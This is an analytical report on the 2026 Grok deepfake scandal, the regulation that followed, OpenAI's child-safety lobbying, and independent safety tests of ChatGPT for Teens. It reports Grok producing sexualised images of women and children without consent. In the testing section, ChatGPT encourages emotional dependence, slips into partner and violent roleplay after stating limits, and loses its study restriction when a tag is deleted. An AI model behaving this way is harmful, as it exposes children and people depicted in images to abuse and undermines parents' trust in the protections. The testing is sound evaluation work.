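Vergnolle doubts that another prohibition was the best response. She argues that X already had to assess and reduce the risks of its service, and that the scandal happened because it didn't. She wants the Commission to establish that platforms can't leave integrated services out of their reports. If regulators can't secure serious consequences in a case involving CSAM, she expects them to do worse on disinformation or addictive design, where the law is more open to dispute. She also notes that the US government is pressing Europe to enforce the DSA less.

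Vergnolle describes the estimated 23,000 sexualised images of children as CSAM, but that estimate includes swimwear pictures, so some of the images may not have met the legal definition. The Commission could still act on the clearest cases, and the DSA requires platforms to consider risks to fundamental rights and the risk of gender-based violence. X's duty to assess Grok therefore didn't depend on every image being illegal.

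Supporters of an explicit ban also had a good reason. The DSA applies to online platforms and search engines, so it could cover Grok inside X but not separate nudification apps, as Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* pointed out. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament who helped lead work on the law, told Euronews (2026) that people had seen "a lacuna in the law" on deepfakes. AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* argued that the DSA mainly addresses how such content spreads. The campaign group wanted to ban the tools themselves, including general ones such as face-swapping apps when people can use them to make sexual deepfakes.

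Vergnolle has the better argument about X in January 2026, because the ban did not apply then and any penalty for that period has to come from older laws. Her opponents are more convincing about private tools, since rules on what large platforms publish give little help to a woman whose colleague uses an app to make a naked picture of her.

When an AI system is built into a very large platform, the Commission enforces the AI Act's rules and starts its assessment with the platform's risk report under the DSA. X's reports left Grok out. The Commission's AI Office can still investigate independently, but the new ban will be easier to enforce if the Commission first makes X report its risks honestly.

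In June, a national regulator said the EU had not fully defined how national authorities and the AI Office would divide enforcement, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*. The regulation makes the Commission the main enforcer for systems like Grok, but small apps from little-known companies could be harder to police.

### British and American rules on removing images

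Britain also passed legislation to ban nudification tools and to require platforms to take down non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a report. In May, Ofcom's *Platforms should use detection technology to stop spread of illegal intimate images* (2026) recommended that certain platforms use hash matching, the fingerprinting technique that OpenAI and others use against known CSAM. Ofcom (2026) gave them until 30 September to introduce it or show that another method worked equally well. It planned to consult on the 48-hour rule by the end of the year.

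StopNCII, a database of image hashes, lets a victim create the hash on her own device, so she doesn't have to send anyone the picture. Participating platforms can then block copies. Grok made a new picture each time, so hash matching would not have stopped the first post, but it could have limited how far the picture spread.

Ofcom is focusing first on pornography sites and messaging services. By late October it had contacted 25 services it considered high-risk and opened investigations into two unnamed adult sites, according to its *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026). Some services blocked British users instead of complying.

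The main American law, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, predates the scandal. It makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish non-consensual intimate images, including realistic AI-generated ones. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal requirement, but platforms had a year to prepare for it, so women whose images Grok had altered could not rely on it until May 2026.

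Even now, the Act would help only some victims. Its definition of an intimate image requires nudity or sexually explicit conduct, which excludes most bikini pictures. Victims must also find and report each image, and the Act does not require an AI company to stop its tool from making more.

### American investigations and lawsuits

On 14 January, California announced an investigation that targeted the production of the images more directly. *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, by the law firm CMS, describes the investigation as similar to Ofcom's and notes that X announced its restrictions under the combined pressure. X announced them on the same day as California's investigation, so the state's influence is difficult to separate from that of the governments that had acted earlier.

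Private plaintiffs have accused xAI of more than the regulators have. Vergnolle notes that an amended complaint alleges xAI failed to use "industry-standard guardrails." She also refers to accusations that xAI trained Grok on CSAM. The Guardian covered those accusations in a September article about a lawsuit. Neither allegation has been proven.

In Reuters' tests, rival chatbots refused requests that Grok often allowed, which gives the first claim some support. The claim about training data is harder to assess from outside, because Grok's output alone can't show what xAI used to train it. A model can produce sexualised images of children even if its training data contained none, by combining what it has learned from ordinary pictures of children and from adult pornography.

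### What remained on Grok after the restrictions

In June, five months after X announced its block, WIRED found that Grok was still hosting explicit deepfakes of well-known women. xAI removed the links WIRED had found, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). Critics said that Grok's permissive rules left it open to more abuse.

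The finding is solid evidence that xAI was not removing this material reliably, but weaker evidence of what Grok would still generate in June, because some of the images could have been older. It is also unclear how many links remain beyond those deleted after a journalist found them. The EU ban requires providers to correct reported misuse and to have safeguards that work before anyone complains.

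In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) repeated a Reuters finding that Grok still made sexualised images when users said the people in them had not consented. The article does not date the tests, but its description matches those Reuters ran soon after the January restrictions, so the finding should not count as new evidence about Grok in the autumn.

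Ofcom's own tests could give a more systematic answer. Ofcom planned to run them in February and March, but its October update on the investigation did not include the results.

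## How OpenAI and its rivals positioned themselves on child safety in 2026

While regulators investigated Grok, OpenAI spent much of 2026 proposing rules on child safety. It backed a California ballot measure in January, published a blueprint against child sexual exploitation in April and called for an international institute in June. In August it endorsed a California law, and in November it signed a charter in Paris. Apart from the April blueprint, which dealt mainly with children depicted in images, the campaign was mostly about children who use chatbots, as was Lehane's list in Davos.

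### The California ballot measure

The ballot measure grew out of a fight over two bills in 2025. Governor Newsom signed SB 243, which makes companies that run companion chatbots prepare for users who express suicidal thoughts and remind children that they are talking to AI. He vetoed AB 1064, the bill OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed. It would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or have sexually explicit exchanges with them.

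CalMatters reported that a technology trade group came to support SB 243 after lawmakers changed it, while Common Sense Media withdrew its support and backed AB 1064. James Steyer, Common Sense Media's chief executive, called the law Newsom signed "basically a Nothing Burger," according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*.

Altman announced erotica for ChatGPT less than a day after the veto of AB 1064. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the assemblymember who wrote the bill, accused OpenAI of announcing "the exact features that make their products the most dangerous for kids," in her office's *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025). Altman had promised erotica only to verified adults, so the plan didn't contradict OpenAI's stated position on teenagers. But under AB 1064, OpenAI could have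 been legally responsible if minors got past its age checks.

Although he vetoed the bill, Newsom promised to work on another in 2026, according to California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). OpenAI therefore knew by October 2025, more than two months before the surge of images on X, that California would probably regulate chatbots for children again.

OpenAI and Common Sense Media each prepared a ballot measure. OpenAI's largely restated existing law, while Common Sense Media's contained new bans, according to CalMatters. Under both texts, the measure with more "yes" votes would win, so OpenAI's milder measure could have cancelled out the stricter one even if voters approved both.

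On 9 January 2026 the two organisations merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which Common Sense Media wrote. Besides the rules on age assurance, romantic roleplay and advertising, Common Sense Media listed these requirements for AI companies:

- get a parent's consent before selling or sharing a child's data
- provide parental controls, with alerts if a child shows signs of self-harm
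- assess the risks to children every year and submit to independent audits
- answer to the California attorney general, who could investigate them and seek financial penalties.

Lehane told KQED that Common Sense Media had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, and that building trust was "incredibly important for the societal license to be able to operate." His comments show that OpenAI saw a business reason for supporting the measure, though that doesn't mean the measure was bad for children.

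Other child-safety groups objected within weeks. In a letter to lawmakers, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) and Tech Oversight California argued that the measure defined the harms it covered too narrowly, as "severe harms," and left out emotional distress, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. If a chatbot made a 14-year-old anxious and withdrawn but she never hurt herself, the company might not be liable.

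John Bennett, who directs CITED, also complained that Steyer had negotiated with OpenAI alone, without the groups that usually lobbied beside him. He worried too that lawmakers would need a two-thirds vote to change the measure once voters had approved it, when the technology was moving so quickly that a rule written in 2026 might need changing a year or two later. State senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, had a similar objection. He understood the measure to be an amendment to the state constitution, as KQED and CalMatters also reported, although Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative to regulate* describes it as a change to ordinary state law.

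Common Sense Media replied that its text would be the strongest law of its kind in the country, whether voters or the legislature passed it. Steyer had said from the start that he would use any available political route.

In March a wider coalition, including the digital rights group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure. At least seven families had sued OpenAI over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations (EPIC, 2026), and the coalition wrote that "a company with this record does not get to write the rules." EPIC (2026) said that the measure limited families' ability to sue.

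The way OpenAI paid for the campaign made that charge more convincing. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had pledged $10 million, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding*. Much of the campaigning went through the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, which Futurism, relaying the San Francisco Standard, calls a front group founded by lawyers working for OpenAI. Several child-safety organisations supported the coalition without knowing who was paying. One nonprofit leader told the Standard that it left "a very grimy feeling," according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily*.

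OpenAI publicly supported the measure, which it had announced jointly with Common Sense Media, but it hid its role in the coalition from some of its allies. That was a poor way to build the trust Lehane had described, because those organisations were lending their names to a campaign whose main funder they might have refused to work with.

OpenAI and Common Sense Media eventually dropped the measure, and it never reached the voters.

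### Adam's Law

Bauer-Kahan, Padilla and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks jointly wrote SB 1119, a California bill named after Adam Raine that uses many of the ballot measure's ideas. The committee's July analysis describes the bill as an attempt to build on the measure's framework, including age assurance, risk assessments, content restrictions and audits. OpenAI thus helped set the bill's starting point even though its campaign had failed.

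The text changed considerably over the summer. California State Senate's *A Victory for Children* sets out the version that lawmakers passed on 31 August. On three points, the versions compare like this:

| | Ballot measure, January | SB 1119, late June | SB 1119 as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Telling parents** | Alerts if a child shows signs of self-harm | Notice within 12 hours, on linked accounts, of a substantial risk of any of several harms | Notice of a credible threat of imminent self-harm, or of self-harm the company knows about |
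| **Chatbot's memory** | No rule in Common Sense Media's summary | Company deletes a child's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agrees to memory | Limits on memory, which only a parent can change |
| **Lawsuits by families** | Summary mentions only enforcement by the attorney general | Children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, can sue over violations generally | Families can sue over crisis referrals, notice to parents, default settings and harmful outputs |

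The final law gave families a better route to court than the ballot measure seems to have offered, which supports the critics who wanted the legislature to handle the issue. But it was narrower than the June bill. Lawmakers cut back the right to sue on Friday 28 August, three days before the vote, and Altman had tried to speak to Newsom about the bill that week, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom Before Kids’ AI Chatbot Safety*, which relays a Politico report. Someone familiar with the matter denied that the two spoke directly that week.

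OpenAI's letter of support is dated the same Friday. The timing is consistent with OpenAI endorsing the bill once it had become acceptable, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI obtained the change. A group of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce had pressed for looser requirements, opposing the bill unless lawmakers eased them.

The rule on memory reveals more about what OpenAI wanted. In the letter, OpenAI (2026) praised lawmakers for preserving "responsible uses of memory" and argued that memory helps ChatGPT notice worrying patterns in what a teenager writes. That is plausible, since a single gloomy message means less than a month of them. But a chatbot that remembers a child's secrets also seems more like a friend, which is one of the dangers the law was meant to reduce. Memory also makes it harder for users to switch to a competitor.

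OpenAI's letter also welcomed the bill for recognising that "AI is not social media." Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September along with twelve other bills on children and the internet, as Lecher reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). One of the others requires social media companies to remove features such as infinite scroll for users under 16 or keep those users off their platforms. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thought that law would work as a complete ban. The distinction between AI and social media mattered commercially because teenagers can keep using ChatGPT under SB 1119, though with time limits.

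Some advocates speculated early in the year that OpenAI had approached Common Sense Media because it feared a ban for under-16s, like Australia's ban on social media. OpenAI's letter fits that explanation fairly well.

### The Child Safety Blueprint

On 8 April, between the ballot campaign and SB 1119, OpenAI published proposals on child sexual exploitation, the part of its campaign most closely related to the Grok scandal. OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) is mainly about CSAM, grooming and the reports that companies send to NCMEC.

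OpenAI asked US states for three changes to the law. The first was to state clearly that CSAM laws cover AI-generated and digitally altered images. By August 2025, 45 states had already passed such laws, so this would mostly fill gaps. The second was to make it a crime to attempt to produce the material, even if the AI system refuses. The third was to protect companies from liability when they search for abuse material, report it or test their own systems in good faith.

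The third request would help OpenAI directly. In 2025 it complained that American law prevented it from testing whether its models could produce CSAM, and the Blueprint asks federal policymakers to allow such tests in cooperation with the Department of Justice. The public would benefit too, because a company can't easily fix a weakness it isn't allowed to look for. But a broad legal protection could excuse careless companies. OpenAI wrote that the protection should not cover negligent, reckless or unlawful conduct, though lawmakers would have to define good faith precisely for that limit to have much effect.

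Most of the other proposals concern companies. Suppose a man uploads a girl's photo to a chatbot and asks for a sexual image of her. Under OpenAI's recommendations, the company would:

1. detect the request, including repeated attempts to reword it
2. refuse to make the image, and slow down or escalate the account if his behaviour suggests he wants to exploit a child
3. have a person review the serious cases
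4. send NCMEC one report with the account's details, the photo, the prompt, the likely location and the times, rather than a separate report for each file.

This is a much better answer to the Grok scandal than anything Lehane listed in Davos, because it applies to people of any age who make such images. It would also have addressed the weakness NCMEC found in xAI's reports.

The Blueprint still has two large gaps. It covers only children, so it does nothing for the women who made up most of Grok's victims. It also uses the term CSAM without defining how sexual an image has to be, so the legal changes might not cover an edit that put a schoolgirl in an ordinary bikini. OpenAI does, however, tell companies to look for signs of "child sexualization" more generally.

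The Blueprint places hardly any obligations on OpenAI itself. It lists what "providers should" do, with no deadline, no target for refusals and no penalty, and OpenAI already did much of what the Blueprint recommended. Jeff Jackson and Derek Brown, the attorneys general of North Carolina and Utah, welcomed the document in its foreword but added that a voluntary framework depends on "the specificity of its commitments" and on companies' willingness to answer for them. Their warning is more telling because they work with OpenAI, which is the industry co-chair of an AI task force that they also co-chair.

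Fairplay, a nonprofit that campaigns against marketing to children, was harsher. In its *Statement on OpenAI Child Safety Blueprint* (2026), director Josh Golin accused Altman of seeking good publicity with "half-measures." He listed harms the Blueprint didn't deal with, such as suicide, unhealthy attachment and sexual roleplay between minors and chatbots.

Part of that criticism is unfair. OpenAI had written about those harms elsewhere, in its Teen Safety Blueprint and its Under-18 Principles, and a document on sexual exploitation doesn't have to cover everything. Golin had a stronger case when he told OpenAI to stop obstructing state bills that would hold it accountable. By then, OpenAI had opposed one stricter California bill, and a coalition was demanding that it withdraw its own.

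### From the G7 summit to Paris

On 2 June, before the G7 summit of seven large democracies in Évian, France, OpenAI proposed an international institute for youth AI safety. OpenAI's *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* leaves open whether governments should create a new body or give an existing national AI institute a global role. The institute would share evidence and write guidance, but OpenAI left enforcement to national laws.

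OpenAI also published nine principles for companies and lawmakers, including annual risk assessments, parental controls, limits on targeted advertising, emergency protocols and independent audits to common standards. The first principle is that companies should identify minors by means such as "effective, privacy-preserving age estimation," and use the safer settings when they can't tell whether a user is a minor. By June, OpenAI was asking other companies for an approach much closer to its own than the age verification Lehane had called for in January.

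Common Sense Media's institute later found that ChatGPT accounts stayed on adult settings after testers said they were 13, so OpenAI had not fully met its own first principle. The principles also barely cover how AI depicts children. One addresses exploitation and sexual content, but its rule on AI-generated material is about what is unsuitable for children to see.

The G7 leaders' statement resembled part of this. They called on companies to apply "safety settings by default for children and youth," with parental controls and age assurance (New Kerala, 2026). France, the host, already had online child protection on its agenda, and parental controls and age checks were common proposals by then, so OpenAI may have been following the governments as much as leading them through its lobbying.

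France, Spain and Kenya launched a coalition on children's rights and AI on the sidelines of a United Nations meeting in July, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *Launch of the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection in the Age* (2026). The coalition brought together 18 states and several UN agencies. UNICEF's *Coalition launched to advance children's rights in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) places the launch in Geneva on 7 July.

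In November, OpenAI signed a charter on safer AI for children at the Paris Peace Forum and pledged $2 million to the coalition's research network. According to OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*, the researchers keep control of their conclusions, and the network will publish negative and inconclusive findings. These are good safeguards for the researchers' independence, because a company that pays for research can otherwise bury findings it dislikes.

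The money is a firm but small commitment, a fifth of what OpenAI had reportedly pledged to the abandoned ballot campaign. The charter's principles are harder to assess because OpenAI described them without mentioning any change it had to make to ChatGPT.

OpenAI and its foundation also fund organisations that work on youth safety. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit behind the company, supports Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute. OpenAI has also supported groups in Europe, including an Italian helpline that is building a mental health platform for teenagers, according to the company's *Advancing youth safety in EMEA*. Funding can make an organisation reluctant to criticise its donor, but the institute still published unfavourable results about ChatGPT.

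### How OpenAI's position compared with its rivals'

OpenAI campaigned unusually heavily on child safety, but the companies' products and conduct are a better basis for comparison than their statements. The companies differed most over sexual content and romantic chatbots.

xAI was the most permissive of the large developers on sexual content for adults, offering a spicy mode and the companion Ani. OpenAI had shelved its plan for erotic text, and Google's chatbot did not usually allow sexual images.

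Meta had a worse record than OpenAI on romantic chatbots for minors. In 2025, a leaked copy of Meta's rules showed that it had allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Demand Progress cites a Reuters report that Meta staff were working on romance chatbots open to under-18s, and that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had rejected parental controls for them. These reports cover Meta's earlier rules and plans, so they don't show what its chatbots allow today. OpenAI's Under-18 Principles prohibit romantic engagement with teenagers. O'Leary (2026) adds in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* that ChatGPT may not claim to be sentient or encourage teenagers to depend on it emotionally.

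California's new law should narrow some of these differences. Its definition of a companion chatbot depends on what the system can do, such as meeting "a user's social needs" and keeping up a relationship over several conversations. Character.AI and Replika clearly fall under it. General chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Anthropic's Claude probably do too, despite not being sold as companions. All of them would then have to do the following for Californian children:

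- **Age:** Companies must use an age-bracket signal, a marker of the user's age range that a separate California law requires. They can't simply rely on a minimum age in their terms of service.
- **Companion-style bots:** The law doesn't ban them for minors, but companies can be liable if they fail to take reasonable steps against romantic roleplay, excessive flattery and attempts to isolate a child from family and friends.
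- **Sexual content:** The same liability covers sexually explicit material shown to children. Erotica for adults remains a choice for each company.

The law would therefore require xAI to keep a 15-year-old away from a companion like Ani, but it would not stop an adult from using Grok to alter that 15-year-old's photo. The June version gave companies until 1 July 2027 to put most of its protections in place.

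OpenAI endorsed the law, which set it apart from much of the industry. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition had opposed the bill unless lawmakers changed it, and the trade group TechNet complained that it overlapped with SB 243. By the time OpenAI declared its support, however, the bill had enough votes to pass. The Senate passed it 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4.

### Whether OpenAI was writing rules for its own benefit

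Critics of OpenAI's campaign argued that a company that helps write the rules will choose ones it can easily follow. There is good evidence for this. OpenAI's original ballot measure mostly repeated existing law. The company fought AB 1064, which would have restricted what it could offer, and then supported measures built around age assurance and parental controls, both of which it already had. The G7 principles describe ChatGPT's existing approach so closely that OpenAI's announcement lists the product features that match them.

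Such rules can also burden smaller competitors more. The American Innovators Network argued that SB 1119 would impose disproportionate costs on startups. An annual independent audit is a small expense for OpenAI but could be a serious one for a firm with ten employees, so OpenAI could gain from a strict law even while paying to comply with it. This isn't a reason to exempt small firms, since their chatbots can harm a child as much as a large company's can.

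OpenAI argues that one company's safeguards are not enough. *Introducing the Child Safety Blueprint* says the company's work with NCMEC and the police had shown where the industry needed "stronger, shared standards." The Grok scandal is the best argument for this. ChatGPT refused many of the requests that Grok carried out, but that did not protect the women and children whose photos were on X. Similarly, a 14-year-old can open another app if ChatGPT refuses to play her boyfriend.

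Both sides can be right, because a rule can protect children and also suit OpenAI. The test is whether the company accepts rules that work against its interests, and SB 1119 is mixed evidence on that. OpenAI accepted time limits, audits and lawsuits by families, none of which it would want. But by then lawmakers had limited the lawsuits and softened the memory rule, and the law still lets companies show children "age-appropriate contextual advertising" if they label it. The ballot measure would have prohibited advertising aimed at children, though the two texts may define such advertising differently.

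In September, OpenAI endorsed four California AI bills, including SB 1119, while asking Congress for mandatory national rules on advanced AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. A national standard could protect children in states that have no law, but it could also replace stronger state laws if Congress chose to override them. Demand Progress accused people behind OpenAI, Meta and Palantir of spending millions to remove AI safeguards. OpenAI is not responsible for everything its founders do with their own money, but that spending makes it reasonable to ask which state laws a national rule would leave in place.

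### Why child safety became so prominent

It is tempting to explain all this by the Grok scandal, since governments and journalists talked about little else in AI that January. The dates mostly point elsewhere:

| Date | Event | Children mainly concerned |
|---|---|---|
| August–September 2025 | The Raines sue; the FTC opens its inquiry; OpenAI announces parental controls and age prediction | Users |
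| October 2025 | Newsom signs SB 243, vetoes AB 1064 and promises another bill | Users |
| Late December 2025–January 2026 | Grok's images spread on X | Depicted |
| 9 January 2026 | OpenAI and Common Sense Media merge their ballot measures | Users |
| 8 April 2026 | OpenAI publishes the Child Safety Blueprint | Depicted |
| June–November 2026 | OpenAI backs the G7 principles, SB 1119 and the Paris charter | Users |

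Most of OpenAI's later proposals continued work it had begun before the scandal and addressed a different problem. Lawsuits over deaths and the threat of state laws explain them most convincingly. The Raines' case gave SB 1119 its name, and Newsom's promise of another bill gave OpenAI a reason to propose its own text early. Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026), published while the Grok images were still spreading, attributed the merger to pressure over "how chatbots are interacting with minors."

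State attorneys general added to that pressure. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had told OpenAI in September 2025 that he had "serious concerns" about ChatGPT and children. Attorneys general from 42 states later wrote to several AI developers about flattering and delusional answers. The FTC's inquiry probably added pressure too, though the states could do more to OpenAI in the short term.

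The Blueprint is the only document that the Grok scandal could plausibly have prompted. It came three months after the surge and covers digitally altered images of children, which were central to the scandal. But OpenAI had other possible reasons to publish it. OpenAI already had extensive measures against CSAM in 2025, its reports to NCMEC had risen steeply that year, and more than half of the state laws on AI-generated abuse material dated from 2024 or 2025. The Blueprint doesn't mention Grok or xAI. The scandal may well have led OpenAI to publish the Blueprint sooner or brought it more attention, but OpenAI could have written much the same document without the scandal.

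Elections also help explain the timing. A ballot measure needs voters' support, and Steyer said Common Sense Media's polling showed overwhelming support for stronger protections among Californians of every party. In his January newsletter, Lehane had suggested child safety to midterm candidates as a campaign theme. But elections can't fully explain the timing, because OpenAI signed the Paris charter after the midterms, when it no longer had an American vote to influence.

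Commercial plans had a more lasting influence. Adult mode gave OpenAI a reason to sort adults from children, but the company continued its campaign after shelving adult mode in March. Its more durable interest was in keeping teenagers as users. O'Leary wrote that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT turn to it for learning, information or similar purposes in a given week, and she presented SB 1119 as a way to protect them without taking it away. For a company that expects those teenagers to pay for ChatGPT as adults, strict rules on how they use it are much better than a law that keeps them off it.

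## Tests of OpenAI's protections for children, August to November 2026

OpenAI's case for letting teenagers keep ChatGPT depended on its protections working. The company released a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026 and tools against CSAM in November. Common Sense Media tested the teenage version at length, but most of the evidence about the November tools comes from OpenAI.

### ChatGPT for Teens

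The new version of the under-18 experience is called ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI began releasing it worldwide on 18 August and expected to finish within two weeks, The Next Web reported. Users get it automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17, or if age prediction classes them as under 18.

The Youth AI Safety Institute, the part of Common Sense Media that tested ChatGPT's version for teenagers, describes it as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features that ChatGPT turns on for teenagers' accounts. It is not a separate app or AI model, but OpenAI also gave its usual model extra safety training for conversations with teenagers, according to *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card (the document on safety tests that OpenAI publishes with a model).

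ChatGPT should refuse sexual, romantic and violent roleplay with these users, and limit what they see about self-harm, eating disorders and dangerous activities. In August OpenAI also tightened its rules on how the chatbot presents itself. It should not use romantic wording, foster emotional dependence, or suggest that it is conscious or has emotions. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, said it also shouldn't call itself a friend. Teenagers get reminders to take a break, which include a notice that they are talking to an AI.

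Torney and Radesky noted that teenagers can still set ChatGPT's style to be more "friendly," "warm" and "enthusiastic," which are some of the qualities that make a chatbot feel like a friend.

Much of the launch was about homework. In Study mode, ChatGPT gives hints and asks questions instead of supplying the answer. A parent or teenager can set Study Hours, during which new chats start in this mode. Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) also describes reminders that appear when a teenager seems to be taking a shortcut. OpenAI promised to add alerts about eating disorders to the self-harm alerts that parents with linked accounts could already receive. The new alerts began on 10 September, more than three weeks after the announcement.

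### How Common Sense Media tested it

The institute had tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts between 13 July and 17 August. After the launch, it repeated the same prompts from 25 August to 28 September, for a total of more than 4,000. The testers used accounts with stated ages from 13 to 17, some linked to a parent's account, and a few accounts with a stated age of 19.

Before the mental health tests, three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided that 201 of the 390 prompts called for a crisis resource. Setting this standard in advance was good practice, because nobody could adjust it to fit the answers. Testers then recorded whether each answer named a hotline, a particular kind of professional or a general medical resource, and whether it encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult.

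The institute published its results on 7 October and rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. It asked OpenAI to stop marketing the teenage version and keep teenagers off ChatGPT until independent tests showed that the protections worked. Bonifacic (2026) reported failures in five areas in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. The institute's own summary covers parental alerts, help in a crisis, friend-like conversation, homework, and teenagers who register as adults.

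For five severe harms, Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute expects a product to recognise at least 95% of the prompts that call for help. ChatGPT fell short on three: suicide and self-harm, psychosis and mania, and eating disorders. The rating is not an average, so any such failure is enough for an "unacceptable" score on keeping children safe, even if the product does well elsewhere. The institute lists the same rating for Grok, but that doesn't mean the two chatbots caused similar harm. The testers found that ChatGPT did not directly facilitate suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and that it refused every request for romantic or sexual roleplay.

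### Alerts that parents did not receive

To test parental alerts, testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account and posed as four invented teenagers in crisis. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all contained explicit statements about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. No parent account received an alert, although OpenAI aims to send one within an hour.

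When OpenAI reviewed a draft of the report, it told the institute that accounts had to be linked for about three hours before alerts would work. It then added this requirement to its help pages. Some of the test accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. The institute stood by its conclusion.

Accounts linked for less than three hours can't show whether OpenAI's software recognises a crisis, so the useful sample is smaller than it first appears. The institute doesn't say how many of these accounts there were. But OpenAI had not told parents about the delay, and a mother who linked the accounts because she was worried about her son that evening would reasonably have expected the alerts to work straight away.

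Alerts did arrive in the longer tests. Over several weeks before the launch, testers sent 990 prompts from an account with a stated age of 13, and 541 of them called for a crisis resource. The linked parent received two alerts, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after it. On another account, tested after the launch, 251 of 450 prompts called for a resource, and two alerts arrived, both within an hour of the relevant conversations.

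The institute concluded that the alerts depended more on an account's history than on how serious a message was. That would be a bad design for a teenager who has long used ChatGPT for algebra and then mentions suicide for the first time. But four alerts are too few to establish the institute's conclusion. Comparing two alerts with 251 prompts is also a little unfair, since a parent needs only one timely warning. The new accounts are better evidence of a fault, because none of them produced an alert.

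### Help in a crisis

The clinical reviewers approved of much of ChatGPT's advice to a teenager in trouble, especially on eating disorders, where it refused to help with dangerous dieting or with hiding symptoms from a parent. ChatGPT suggested talking to a trusted adult in 94% of the 201 cases after the launch, up from 87% before it.

It became less likely to name a hotline, and the change varied greatly by subject:

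| Subject of the prompts | Answers naming a hotline, before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Mood | 44% | 0% |
| Mania | 25% | 0% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |
| All 201 prompts | 33% | 23% |

Referrals to a particular kind of professional fell from 68% to 58%. The share of answers that named any hotline, professional or medical resource fell only from 77% to 74%, a difference of about six prompts that could easily be chance. Overall, answers to about 20 fewer prompts named a hotline, a drop that is harder to attribute to chance.

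Before the launch, almost every answer to these 201 prompts contained a question, often to check whether the teenager was in immediate danger. After it, only 13% did. The answers were also about half as long but harder to read. Their reading level rose from roughly eighth grade to tenth grade on a standard readability formula. A frightened 13-year-old might well prefer a short answer, but not one full of clinical vocabulary.

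ChatGPT for Teens may not have caused these changes. OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's everyday models on 6 August, during the first round of tests. According to OpenAI's system card, the new GPT-5.6 Sol gave answers about a fifth shorter than its predecessor's on a general health test, so the model may explain part of the difference. The institute acknowledges that it can't separate the effects of a new model from those of the new teenage settings.

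### Friend-like conversation and homework

The institute also sent ChatGPT 168 prompts about friendship, growing up and similar subjects from a 13-year-old's account and a 17-year-old's. The answers were mostly the same as before the launch. ChatGPT still said it liked certain things, and when a tester said friends were worried about how much the tester talked to it, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

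It turned down direct declarations of love, but sometimes accepted the role of partner when a tester spoke as if they were a couple. In some violent roleplays, it stated a limit and then continued the scene. The break reminders appeared only twice in nearly 2,000 prompts, both times in very long conversations. When testers spread almost 400 prompts over several chats in three hours, they saw none.

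The homework protection was the easiest to defeat. During Study Hours, ChatGPT puts a short tag in front of each message. A teenager who deleted the tag got the ordinary chatbot, which completed every assignment. Even with the tag in place, 43% of answers on the 13-year-old's account came with a "Show me the answer" option. When Study mode was off, reminders appeared in 91% of the 80 tests, but ChatGPT did the homework in all of them. Before the launch, it had done about 80% of the homework.

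OpenAI told the institute that the option gives teenagers agency over how they learn. That is a fair aim for a study tool, but it doesn't fit well with a schedule set by a parent. *ChatGPT for Teens Is an Immediate, Dismal Failure* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that a Business Insider reporter found the same weakness at launch. He posed as a 15-year-old and got most of an essay after a little persistence. OpenAI replied that the feature was only starting to roll out, which was true that day but could not explain similar results in September.

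Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media worried most about what parents would take from the announcement. He told Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, that they would believe ChatGPT would tell them if their child was in trouble, wouldn't act like a friend and wouldn't just do the child's homework. Parents who believe this may watch their children less closely.

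### What simulated accounts can show

The testers were adults pretending to be teenagers. Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* explains that their prompts imitate subjects young people raise. This method is good at finding faults, since a real 14-year-old can also switch off Study mode by deleting a tag if doing so works every time.

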